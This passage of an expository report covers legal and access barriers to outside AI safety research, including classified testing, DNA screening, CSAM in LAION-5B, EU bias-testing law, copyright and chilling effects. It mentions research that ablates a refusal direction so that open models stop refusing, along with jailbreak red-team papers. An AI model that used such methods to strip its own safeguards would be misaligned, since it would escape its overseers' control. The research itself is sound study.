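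The variants were only computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked. Making them to find out would have created the hazard that the screening exists to prevent. The 3% is therefore a proxy, and the share of working toxins that would get through could be higher or lower. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting entirely new harmful ones will be a future challenge.

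The team published its findings in *Science* but withheld the details that would most help an attacker. It sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that reviews who requests access and why. Anyone can read that the flaw existed and roughly how well the patch works, and researchers who doubt the numbers can apply for access to check them.

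This arrangement is better for outside scrutiny than the nuclear classifier's, in which NNSA shared its list with Anthropic and the company offered to share its approach through an industry body. It still depends on the nonprofit's judgement and funding, and a critic whose application fails has no other way to repeat the work. It also suits this study unusually well, because the defenders were a fairly small group of companies that could install a patch before publication, whereas nobody can patch a downloadable model that thousands of people already have.

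### The limits of government testing

For nuclear weapons, government testing has no good substitute, because only cleared experts can check whether a model's answers are correct. Running models on classified systems for these experts is technically feasible. NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified supercomputer, though for research rather than misuse testing.

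But few developers have access to such testing. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the new agreements provide for tests in classified environments. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, and that developers were supplying versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

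Five developers make many of the most capable models, but a university or small company might also release downloadable ones. Zhang and Henderson warn that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, while smaller ones have no clear way to find out whether a model contains restricted data. The smaller companies may need the answer more urgently, since they can't withdraw open weights after releasing them.

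The work has also been slow. NNSA began red teaming sixteen months before Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The classifier can still be used with later models, but findings about Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge are of little use in assessing its successors.

Political disputes unrelated to the testing can interrupt a partnership. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).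 It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude.

Outsiders can't check the results, and this is the hardest drawback of secrecy to reduce. The regulations forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but the public can't see whether officials comply. NNSA could publish a model's score on a secret exam without releasing the questions, but even the score might help an attacker, because a high one would show which chatbot to trust. The government could more safely publish its methods, the number of questions, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

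How much this secrecy reduces safety depends on how much the knowledge matters for making a weapon. Phillips, who had no plutonium, designed a bomb on paper to show that the government should guard the material better. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI makes nuclear secrets easy to reconstruct, governments may need to rely less on restricting information and more on controlling later steps in making a weapon. Outsiders can examine some of those controls, as the DNA screening study did, more easily than they can grade a classified test.

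## Data limits and the study of how models work

Researchers need data to study how a model arrives at its answers, whereas grading those answers requires someone who knows the correct ones. A law may forbid researchers to hold the data, or a developer may decline to share it.

Interpretability researchers usually work from a model's weights. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found a single pattern that controlled refusal, and when they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing. They could not have run this experiment through a chatbot's website, because it changes the model's computation partway through.

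Researchers also need suitable inputs, because a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) depend on what it is processing. To learn how a model recognises threats, a team might record its activations on threatening and polite letters, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

Researchers need a model's training data to answer some questions about how it works. The research institute Ai2 publishes the text used to train its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a tool that searches this text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match can show that a surprising answer is a quotation from the training data.

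Real conversation logs show what happens outside the laboratory. A researcher might use them to study whether a chatbot comes to agree with a user's delusions over several weeks, a change that is hard to reproduce with invented prompts.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, with captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, an index of the web, and stressed that it contains no images (LAION, 2023). The dataset let researchers outside a few large companies study the kind of data that image models learn from, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used it to train the model.

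Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that some of the links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the Stanford team used hashes to find more than 1,000 such images and checked only a subset of the files. The real number was therefore probably higher. LAION immediately withdrew its datasets and told Fortune (2023) that it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them.

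The finding was also a legal problem for anyone who had used the list to download the pictures. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thiel told a reporter that people who had downloaded the full dataset for research certainly had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. Such a laboratory could not safely search its files for the illegal ones.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, using lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Center for Child Protection. According to Data Phoenix, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so the removal should not affect most statistical studies. LAION co-founder Jenia Jitsev acknowledged in a post quoted by 404 Media that the cleaning covered only material LAION's partners already knew about.

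For eight months, researchers had no official copy of the most important public dataset of its kind. This mattered most to people studying the data itself. For example, Mai and colleagues cite a study that searched a model's output for near copies of training images, a comparison that requires the original images. The study found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated examples.

No one knows how many projects stopped, or how many continued with copies people already had. Some studies would have become harder anyway, because links to images stop working over time. Someone who downloaded LAION-5B in 2024 would not have got exactly the pictures that Stable Diffusion was trained on.

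Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but also wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway then removed an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Researchers had often used that version in experiments, so they lost an official source for it, although copies remained elsewhere.

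LAION was partly responsible for the disruption, since its leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the dataset contained CSAM. But Thiel could check the dataset only because LAION had published it. Outsiders cannot run the same check on a company's private training set. If developers conclude that publishing a dataset mainly causes them trouble, they may keep the next one private, and abuse images in it may go unnoticed for longer.

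### Recovering training images from a suspect model

Investigators may want to know whether a particular model learned from real abuse images. One way to find out is to test whether the model reproduces them, but a successful test would create a new copy of an illegal image. Investigators can avoid this by having an authorised organisation compare the training data with hashes of known abuse images, though this requires access to the data.

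For CSAM, the caption would have to describe abuse, and Kale and colleagues conclude that prompting a model with such a caption violates US law. A successful test would be legally worse than an ordinary red-teaming failure because it would produce a near copy of a record of a real child's abuse. The constitutional protection for some images of invented children therefore could not apply.

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular image without generating any images. It compares prediction errors, as loss-based outlier detection does. Mai and colleagues report that existing methods do not reliably achieve the very low false-positive rates that a court would need. The methods work better on small add-on files trained on few images, as CSAM add-ons often are. But the tester must already have the image, so membership inference suits a hotline with an archive better than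 a university.

A related method tests whether a model learned from pictures of a particular person. In principle, a tester could do this with innocent photographs, but the result would not show whether the model had also learned to sexualise that person. Mai and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Even keeping a suspect model for study may carry some legal risk. Guidance in the United States and England treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, which stops offenders from hiding pictures in zip files. If a court applied this to model weights, a researcher who kept the model could be in possession of CSAM.

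That reading seems weak for a large model. A zip file stores each picture exactly, whereas the study of near copies recovered about one in 3,200 of the images the model was most likely to have memorised. The reading is more plausible for an add-on trained on a few dozen pictures, but there is little evidence either way because most research on memorisation has covered other kinds of model.

### Why interpretability audits for CSAM are almost untried

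Kale and colleagues say that using interpretability to audit models for CSAM capability is unexplored. In such an audit, a researcher would normally find activity inside the model that accompanies a concept, then change that activity to see whether the output changes as expected. The first step requires examples of the concept and the second requires output, and few people can lawfully have either when the concept is abuse imagery.

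Gaussian probing, which screens add-ons without producing a picture, is the closest existing method. It can sort files into categories but does not show how a model combines the concept of a child with sexual content.

The law only partly explains why this research is scarce. According to Kale and colleagues, most work on finding concepts inside models has dealt with classification or text, and much less has dealt with image generation. They suggest finding the neurons that let an image model combine two concepts, then weakening those neurons. Researchers could begin with harmless pairs, such as children and glasses, without using any illegal data. If research on harmless pairs is also scarce, a lack of methods or interest must be contributing to the shortage along with legal limits.

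### Why bias tests need sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It gives extra protection to "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, because a leaked list of patients or members of a religious minority can seriously harm the people on it. But testing for discrimination often requires the same information. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias against women is legally easier than testing for bias against Muslims.

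Deleting applicants' ethnicity from a bank's loan data can hide a model's bias without removing it. Without a record of ethnicity, the bank cannot calculate the approval rate for each ethnic group. The model may still discriminate, because postcodes and employment histories can be related to ethnicity.

Guessing ethnicity from names distorts the measured gap in approval rates. For example, a bank might approve 70% of applicants in one group of 500 and 50% in another. If the guesses are right 80% of the time in each group, and the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured rates will be 66% and 54%, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like 12. For groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy of the guesses. Guessing does not avoid the legal problem either, since the EU's highest court has held that inferred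 sensitive information can also be sensitive data.

Researchers can avoid using real people's data by sending the model invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This shows whether the model reacts to the name, but not whether real members of a minority do worse for other reasons, such as more of them having foreign qualifications that the model undervalues.

### The AI Act's permission to test for bias

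The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data to find and correct bias. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These added groups may use the permission only where the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. IAPP confirms that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

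The organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
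- It records why it needed the data.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies that requirement to everyone who relies on the permission.

Article 4a helps independent researchers much less. A company relying on it apparently cannot give the data to an outside auditor and has to delete data that someone might need to repeat the test. These conditions protect the people in the dataset, but they make the company's result harder to check. An auditor could ask the company to run a script and return only the approval rates, but would still have to trust the company's records.

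A university running a downloaded hiring model might argue that it is a deployer. However, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the Act's research exemption and also excludes most testing before release from the Act's scope. Data protection law still applies to such research and testing. A researcher may therefore be exempt from the Act's duties without clearly having its permission to use sensitive data.

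The usual alternatives are explicit consent and the GDPR's research provisions. These provisions make it easier to reuse data collected for another purpose. They also allow research on special categories of personal data, with safeguards, where EU or national law provides a basis. Because national laws differ, a study that is fairly easy in one member state may be difficult in another.

### A second omnibus and the meaning of research

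A separate Digital Omnibus proposal, not yet law, would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February, after which the Parliament and the Council can negotiate.

The Council wants to let companies train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest", while people keep a right to object. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would also permit some use of sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. Both changes would mainly help developers.

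The proposed definition of scientific research matters more to safety researchers, because it would help decide who can use the GDPR's research provisions. The European Commission's version includes work with a commercial aim if it contributes to general knowledge and meets ethical standards. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes competing amendments in Parliament. Some would confirm that training and testing AI can count as research, while others would exclude developing, training or optimising it. One of the two lead negotiators wants to limit the definition to autonomous work in the public interest.

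Excluding training could harm safety work, since researchers often train small models to study how a fault develops. Limiting research to autonomous work might leave out interpretability teams inside companies. But companies could exploit a broad definition as easily as the AI Act's research exemption. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November, proposes defining research by its methods and explicitly including attempts to reproduce earlier results. That would suit outside auditors, who often want to repeat a test that a company says it has passed.

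### Researchers and conversation logs

Companies have good reason to guard their users' conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing a person's name may not hide their identity if the conversation also describes their job and town.

Researchers can instead ask volunteers to share their conversations. In 2024 Wenting Zhao and colleagues published WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with ChatGPT. They offered people free use of the chatbot in return for consent to record and share what they typed. The collection is useful for studying how people try to get harmful answers, but people who know that strangers will read their conversations may not mention suicidal thoughts.

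Developers have far larger collections of logs and can study them under their own privacy policies. Privacy law makes it risky to give these logs to outsiders, but it does not forbid all access. A company could set up a secure research environment, like those proposed for pathogen data, and let approved researchers take away only totals. The decision to offer this is largely the company's.

A copyright case shows that companies can share data under supervision. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI, over its privacy objections, to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers couldn't simply copy this arrangement, because the plaintiffs' lawyers work under court-ordered confidentiality, which a university would have to replace with a contract. But people suing OpenAI can obtain data that safety researchers have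 no comparable right to see.

### Copyright, lawsuits and secrecy

The Pile is a large collection of text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright. EleutherAI later trained its Pythia models on the Pile and published many intermediate versions of each model and the order in which the models had processed the text. Researchers could therefore study when a model learned something and which text it had just processed.

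In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, got the Books3 dataset removed from its main host. The Pythia models, whose training data included Books3, are still available, and researchers can examine their weights without the books. But anyone who wants to trace an output to a passage in Books3 now has to find a copy that may be illegal to share.

In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released a lawful alternative, the Common Pile, with eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. The two models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's older Llama models of similar size. The Common Pile is a good substitute for studying how training data affects a small model, but researchers can't use it to find out what ChatGPT learned from a particular novel.

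European copyright law lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. It does not generally let them publish the copies, which other researchers need to repeat the work. Wyber adds that copyright law relies on the idea of research without defining it, and that the Commission is consulting on a common exception.

Lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their data, because authors can use a list of the books in a training set to identify whom to sue. EleutherAI said in 2025 that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits were the reason they couldn't publish work about data. This account is second-hand, and EleutherAI campaigns for openness, but developers clearly have an incentive to keep their data secret.

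Copyright law does not require a developer to hide its training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted details of its dataset and gave competition and safety as the reasons. The New York Times sued OpenAI nine months later. Fear of lawsuits may have been an unstated reason, since other developers already faced them, but OpenAI would have had commercial reasons for secrecy even if it had faced no legal risk.

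The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Researchers can learn from a summary that a company used a certain website, but they would need the documents themselves to trace a model's answer to its source.

### Which questions the law blocks

| Research question | Who can study it now | Main obstacle for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
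| How does a model represent refusal or a false statement? | Anyone with an open-weight model and ordinary text | Skill and computing power |
| Does the newest Claude or GPT model work the same way inside? | The developer and people it invites | The company's choice to keep the weights private |
| Which documents shaped an answer? | Anyone, if the developer has published the training data | Commercial secrecy, reinforced by copyright risk |
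| Does a hiring model disadvantage a religious minority? | Companies under Article 4a, and researchers with consent or a national legal basis | Privacy law and missing records |
| How do long private conversations go wrong? | Developers, and outsiders working with volunteers | Privacy law and the company's choice |
| How does an image model produce CSAM? | A few authorised bodies, in part | Criminal law |

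Research involving CSAM is the only area where law is clearly the main obstacle. Law is also a serious obstacle to some bias tests. When researchers want logs or training data, legal limits are hard to separate from commercial interests. Law hardly hinders the largest part of interpretability, which examines how language models process lawful text, and repealing all these privacy and copyright rules would not give outsiders access to Claude's weights.

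Without Claude's weights, outsiders cannot check whether a mechanism found in a small open model works the same way in Claude. A company's own interpretability team can check this, but the company decides which results to publish.

These judgements rest more on the wording of the rules and on what researchers have managed to publish than on direct evidence of lost work. The child safety researchers have described their obstacles in detail, but interpretability researchers have given no comparable account of the studies they dropped because of privacy or copyright law.

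## How much research is lost, and how anyone could know

Nobody has counted the AI safety studies that researchers gave up because of a law, a contract or the fear of losing an account. The closest evidence comes from computer security and social media research, where researchers have faced similar risks for longer. Fear of legal action clearly changes some researchers' decisions in those fields, but the number of decisions is uncertain, and the amount of knowledge the public loses as a result is even more uncertain.

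### What counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect includes work that people give up, narrow, delay or hide because they fear legal consequences. Anyone who says a rule chilled a study is assuming that the researcher would have done it, with the same money and data, if the rule had clearly allowed it.

Many studies are abandoned for reasons other than a chilling effect. A team that leaves working attack code out of a paper because criminals could use it is being sensibly cautious, and would probably do the same under any law. Another laboratory may be unable to pay for computing time. Someone who wants to study Claude's weights cannot, because Anthropic keeps them private, and a promise of legal protection would not change that. When a company closes a researcher's account, as has happened to several, that researcher has lost access rather than been deterred. The chilling effect is on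 colleagues who hear about the ban and choose another topic.

Decisions often have several causes. In November 2023, Dang reported for Reuters that a researcher studying how people discuss rape on the social network X had moved the study to another platform, worried both about being sued and about the quality of data gathered without X's official tool. It would be hard to say how much the law contributed to that decision.

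Fear can also limit what a study finds without stopping it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who see a legal risk may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on health chatbots, describes how terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restrict large-scale testing through a browser. Researchers who use a company's API instead may miss behaviour that depends on a user's account history. Their study still counts as completed, even if it no longer answers the original question.

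Abandoned projects rarely leave a record, because no journal publishes them. Surveys about legal threats tend to over-represent people with a grievance and may miss the most frightened. In one attempt to measure the problem, a team at the University of California, San Diego, recruited security researchers to ask companies for permission to test their products. Three withdrew after first showing interest, two of them because they feared retribution from the companies.

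### Gross loss and net loss

Suppose researchers in one country plan 200 safety studies, and a new law then makes some of them risky. The numbers here are invented.

| What happens to the study | Studies | What the field still gets | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead as planned | 140 | Everything | 0 |
| Dropped | 24 | Nothing, but 6 would have run out of money anyway | 18 |
| Replaced by a study of an open model | 24 | Half of the answer, on average | 12 |
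| Moved abroad | 12 | The full answer, a year late | 0 |

The law disrupted 60 studies, or 30% of the plan, which is the gross loss. The net loss to knowledge is equivalent to 30 studies, or 15%. A newspaper that counted only dropped studies would report 12%. The country loses the equivalent of 42 studies, because it no longer hosts the 12 that moved. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, so a survey's wording can double or halve the apparent damage.

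The net figure also depends heavily on how good the substitutes are. The net loss would be about 20 studies if the replacements answered 90% of the original questions, and about 40 if they answered 10%. Surveys of the kind described below don't measure how much of a respondent's question a substitute answered.

Counting studies also treats them all as equally valuable. If researchers mostly drop the riskiest tests, and those would have found the most serious flaws, losing 15% of the studies could mean losing much more than 15% of the useful findings.

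### What security researchers have reported

The most careful numbers come from *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues. They invited 1,369 people who had taken part in public mailing lists about software vulnerabilities. 158 people opened the survey, and 110 (8% of those invited) gave usable answers.

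Respondents used a slider to show how far they agreed that each of five concerns had stopped them from studying a particular target. One was "concerns with legal challenges". The others were that the product was unpopular, that they lacked data, that they lacked computing equipment, and that the work would take too long. Including these four avoided steering respondents towards a legal complaint and let the team compare legal concerns with other obstacles.

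Just over 38% of the 110 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from researching a target. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree about legal concerns as about the average alternative reason. But 40 respondents, more than a third, strongly disagreed that legal concerns had stopped them.

A differently worded question, put to the same people on the same day, gave a figure of roughly 26% of respondents rather than 38%. About half of the respondents said they had feared legal action over their research, and about half of those said the fear had prevented or changed a project. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid a target. They may have thought of "concern" as milder than "fear", or answered carelessly.

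Even for a random sample of 110, the margin of error on the 38% would be about nine percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger problem. If nobody who ignored the invitation had ever avoided a target for legal reasons, the true share among those invited would be about 3%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey doesn't rule out a share well below 38%, or one above it.

The US government's 2016 survey had more respondents but a weaker design. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had brought together companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss how people report software flaws. Volunteers from these groups wrote NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. They promoted an online questionnaire through the press, social media and personal contacts, and received 414 responses from researchers.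 Anyone could take part, so a response rate can't be calculated, and the volunteers acknowledged in the report that they expected a bias towards people already familiar with the subject.

The best-known result of the NTIA survey is that 60% of researchers feared legal action. Researchers were answering a question about what made them hesitate to report a flaw they had already found, and they could tick several answers, including "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action". The result therefore doesn't measure how much research people never began. Even so, 92% said they generally reported flaws in coordination with the company or a third party, and only 4% typically told nobody. NTIA's report concludes that the fear was not a barrier "per se", though it might change how researchers disclose.

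*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, all volunteers. Among those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected what they did. Someone may stand by a finished report after a legal threat and still choose a subject less likely to draw threats next time. If so, published work will understate how much threats affect the choice of topics.

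Interviews show more clearly how such decisions happen. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, a summary for Lawfare, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that researchers abandoned projects, withheld findings and left whole areas of research, though some carried on despite the risk.

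The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because the team chose researchers who had already experienced legal risk. An earlier set of 20 interviews had a similar limit. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* explains that the interviewers asked their first few subjects to suggest others, and people tend to know colleagues with similar experiences. An advocacy group's post, *Above the Parapets*, says that researchers are stockpiling undisclosed flaws "at scale", and mentions three who described being offered life-changing sums for theirs. Those three accounts are alarming, but they do not show how widespread stockpiling is.

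### How far this applies to AI

The security evidence could overstate or understate the effect on AI testers. It could overstate it because the older surveys predate the Supreme Court's 2021 narrowing of the federal hacking statute and the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research, so security researchers now have less to fear from prosecutors. It could understate it because someone testing ChatGPT needs an account, and OpenAI can see the prompts and close the account, whereas someone testing a household gadget can buy one and take it apart at home. Losing an account, the most likely penalty for AI testers, is milder than a lawsuit but much easier to impose.

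Participants in Park and Thomas's study named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk, including hacking and copyright statutes, because their work often seemed to breach terms of service. This finding applies most directly here because most outside testing of commercial AI models raises the same problem.

The San Diego team's experiment recorded what companies did rather than what researchers felt. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 technology companies asking for permission to test a product. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20, excluding cases where the request may not have arrived or the team ended the exchange. Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the published results. AI companies might respond differently, but independent testers who need permission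 probably still have a harder time getting it than professors do.

No published survey seems to have asked a broad sample of AI testers whether fear of legal consequences has stopped a project. Longpre et al. based their account of chilling effects on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also says that companies' terms suppress safety research, but it cites earlier work for this and adds no new measurement.

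*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) includes useful interview questions for organisations that evaluate AI models. The questions cover why an organisation has not reported certain kinds of evaluation, with time, legal risk, reputational damage and lack of resources as possible reasons, and which reason is the most pressing. Ranking the reasons would stop a minor legal worry from counting as the cause of a decision made mainly because of money.

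### When X started charging for its data

Social media research is a rare case in which access changed for almost everyone at once. In February 2023 Twitter, now X, told academics it would end the free service that let them collect about 10 million posts a month. That July it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports critical of the platform.

In September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members and several academic mailing lists at Reuters' request. According to Dang, the 167 respondents reported 30 projects cancelled, 47 stalled, 27 moved to other platforms and 47 continuing. Reuters' combined figure of more than 100 studies cancelled, suspended or changed is accurate, but only 30 of the 151 projects reported, about 20%, had been cancelled outright.

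Of the 167 respondents, 104 cited possible legal action as a concern. However, most respondents gave the changes to data access as their reason for cancelling or pausing research, and nearly every researcher who spoke to Reuters said they could not afford the new prices. The survey is therefore good evidence that research stopped, but much weaker evidence that fear of legal action was the cause.

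Some researchers found substitutes for X. Reddit was their most common choice, ahead of TikTok and YouTube, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with one of the researchers behind the survey. These platforms could replace X for a general study of online harassment, but not for a study of how politicians used X. Some losses also affected more than a single project. Botometer, which other people used to detect automated accounts on Twitter, stopped working without the data.

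*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted publications instead of asking for opinions. The 2025 revision found 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024 that used Twitter data. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13% after the company began charging for data access. If it had grown by another 25% instead, it would have been about 44% higher.

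That comparison probably overstates how much research the change had prevented by 2024, because a fast-growing field usually slows down eventually, and some researchers may have switched from studying Twitter to studying Reddit. It may also understate the later losses, because much of the 2024 research probably used data collected before the change, as Murtfeldt and colleagues point out. A similar count for AI would not show the full effect of a new restriction until several years after it began.

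Researchers who never apply for data can have different reasons. In a survey that received 180 responses, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025) asked researchers why they had not requested data that large platforms must share under the European Union's Digital Services Act. For X, 15 respondents called the application process problematic and only one was not interested in the data. For Google's app store, 29 were not interested, 14 did not know they could ask, and nobody complained about the process. Treating every missing application as evidence of an obstacle would therefore count researchers who did not want the data.

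Anyone can still buy access to most commercial AI models, so AI companies have not closed their services as X did. The X figures are therefore better evidence of what could happen if a company withdrew access than of what its terms of service prevent now.

### Published flaws and missing prosecutions

The best evidence against a large chilling effect is the amount of published research. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 papers from 2023 and 2024 by outside researchers who found weaknesses in released models. The papers describe attacks that use a salesperson's persuasion techniques, automated searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards, and faults in image generators, among other weaknesses. Several of the people asking for legal protection had written some of them.

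So many results in so short a time make it unlikely that terms of service had stopped outside testing, but they don't show how many more there would have been under looser rules. Interest in language models was growing rapidly, so a restriction could have held back a tenth or a third of the work while the total still rose. The mix of topics would be more informative than the total. If fear of legal action deters researchers, we would expect them to avoid commercial products, and tests involving images or tool use, more than the importance of those subjects would predict.

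No prosecution of a good-faith AI tester is publicly known. This is reassuring about how prosecutors have behaved, and a researcher deciding whether to try an ordinary jailbreak should give it considerable weight. It is less useful for measuring lost research, because prosecutions would be rare whether officials left researchers alone or researchers avoided everything that might interest an official.

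Court records would also miss most legal threats. In the 2017 survey, 22% of respondents had received a legal threat, but just under 2% had been defendants in court. Lawyers told Park and Thomas that companies sometimes gave up as soon as a lawyer replied for the researcher. Such a dispute leaves no public trace, though the researcher may have lost money and worried for months. Criminal cases in security research have sometimes gone further, and *Above the Parapets* reports that more than one participant went to prison on a conviction that a court later overturned.

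Companies' statements that they test for child sexual abuse material despite the legal risk are equally hard to interpret, because the companies may be running only the lawful tests.

The evidence shows that legal risk has led some researchers to give up useful work but has not stopped independent testing. The size of the net loss is hard to determine, because a loss of 2% would produce much the same public record as one of 20%, with many papers, hardly any prosecutions, and a steady supply of credible complaints.

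### Studies that could measure the loss

A better survey would invite a random sample from a list of people who do safety research, such as everyone who published an AI safety paper in the past three years. Following up with people who don't reply would matter more than inviting thousands. The survey should also include people who have left the field, since a list of recent authors misses anyone the law deterred from the work entirely.

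SciOPS, a research project that polls scientists, recently ran a survey of roughly this kind on how the political climate since January 2025 had affected academic research. It asked a nationally representative sample of American scientists about specific things they had done because they feared consequences for their work or career. Matias (2026), in *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, reports that 47% had reframed their work and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project.

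Those percentages show why a survey on AI should ask about each source of fear separately, though they do not measure the effect of AI restrictions. In May 2025, for example, the State Department said it would keep foreign researchers out of the country if they worked on misinformation or content moderation. Matias describes an early-career computer scientist working on online safety who stayed at home and changed topic because of that announcement. That researcher might answer yes to a general question about legal fear, although no AI company's terms influenced the decision.

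Some people will not admit to avoiding a test, or to having run an illegal one. A list experiment can help. A random half of the respondents see four ordinary reasons for dropping a project and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus fear of legal action. If the first group averages 1.6 reasons and the second 1.9, about 30% of respondents dropped a project partly from legal fear, and nobody has had to say which reasons were theirs. The method needs a large sample, which may be hard to get in a small field.

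Researchers could file a short plan in a registry when they begin a project, then report a year later whether they completed, changed or dropped it, and why. This would provide the total number of plans, which a list of abandoned projects could not. The registry would have to keep the plans strictly confidential, because a plan to test a model in a legally doubtful way could become evidence against its author. Funders could collect some of the same information more cheaply by adding two questions to their grant reports.

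Universities' ethics boards already keep dated records of proposals and of the changes researchers make to them, so someone could compare the records from before and after a change in the law. But boards mainly review research on people, and many tests of AI models involve none. The San Diego team's own board decided that writing to 75 companies was not human subjects research. Boards also never see ideas that researchers drop before applying. University lawyers probably hear about more of the doubtful cases, but they must keep their clients' affairs confidential.

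The most convincing design would compare places where the law changes with places where it does not. England and Wales will offer an opportunity when their exemption for authorised testers of abuse-image generation comes into operation. Suppose the yearly number of serious child safety tests of image models rises from 10 to 25 there, and from 20 to 28 in the United States, which has no exemption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

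(25 − 10) − (28 − 20) = 7 tests a year

This estimate is right only if the two countries would otherwise have had equal increases. It is also wrong if companies move tests from one country to the other. If American companies would otherwise have run five of the English tests at home, the increases without the move would have been 10 in England and 13 in the United States, and the apparent gain would vanish. Researchers would therefore need to record who ran each test and where they would have run it under the old law.

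Changes in company policy provide more cases to compare. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research in 2024, so one could check whether independent studies of its models then increased faster than studies of models from companies that made no such promise. Differences in the products' popularity would complicate the comparison, but a dozen policy changes at different times would be more informative than one.

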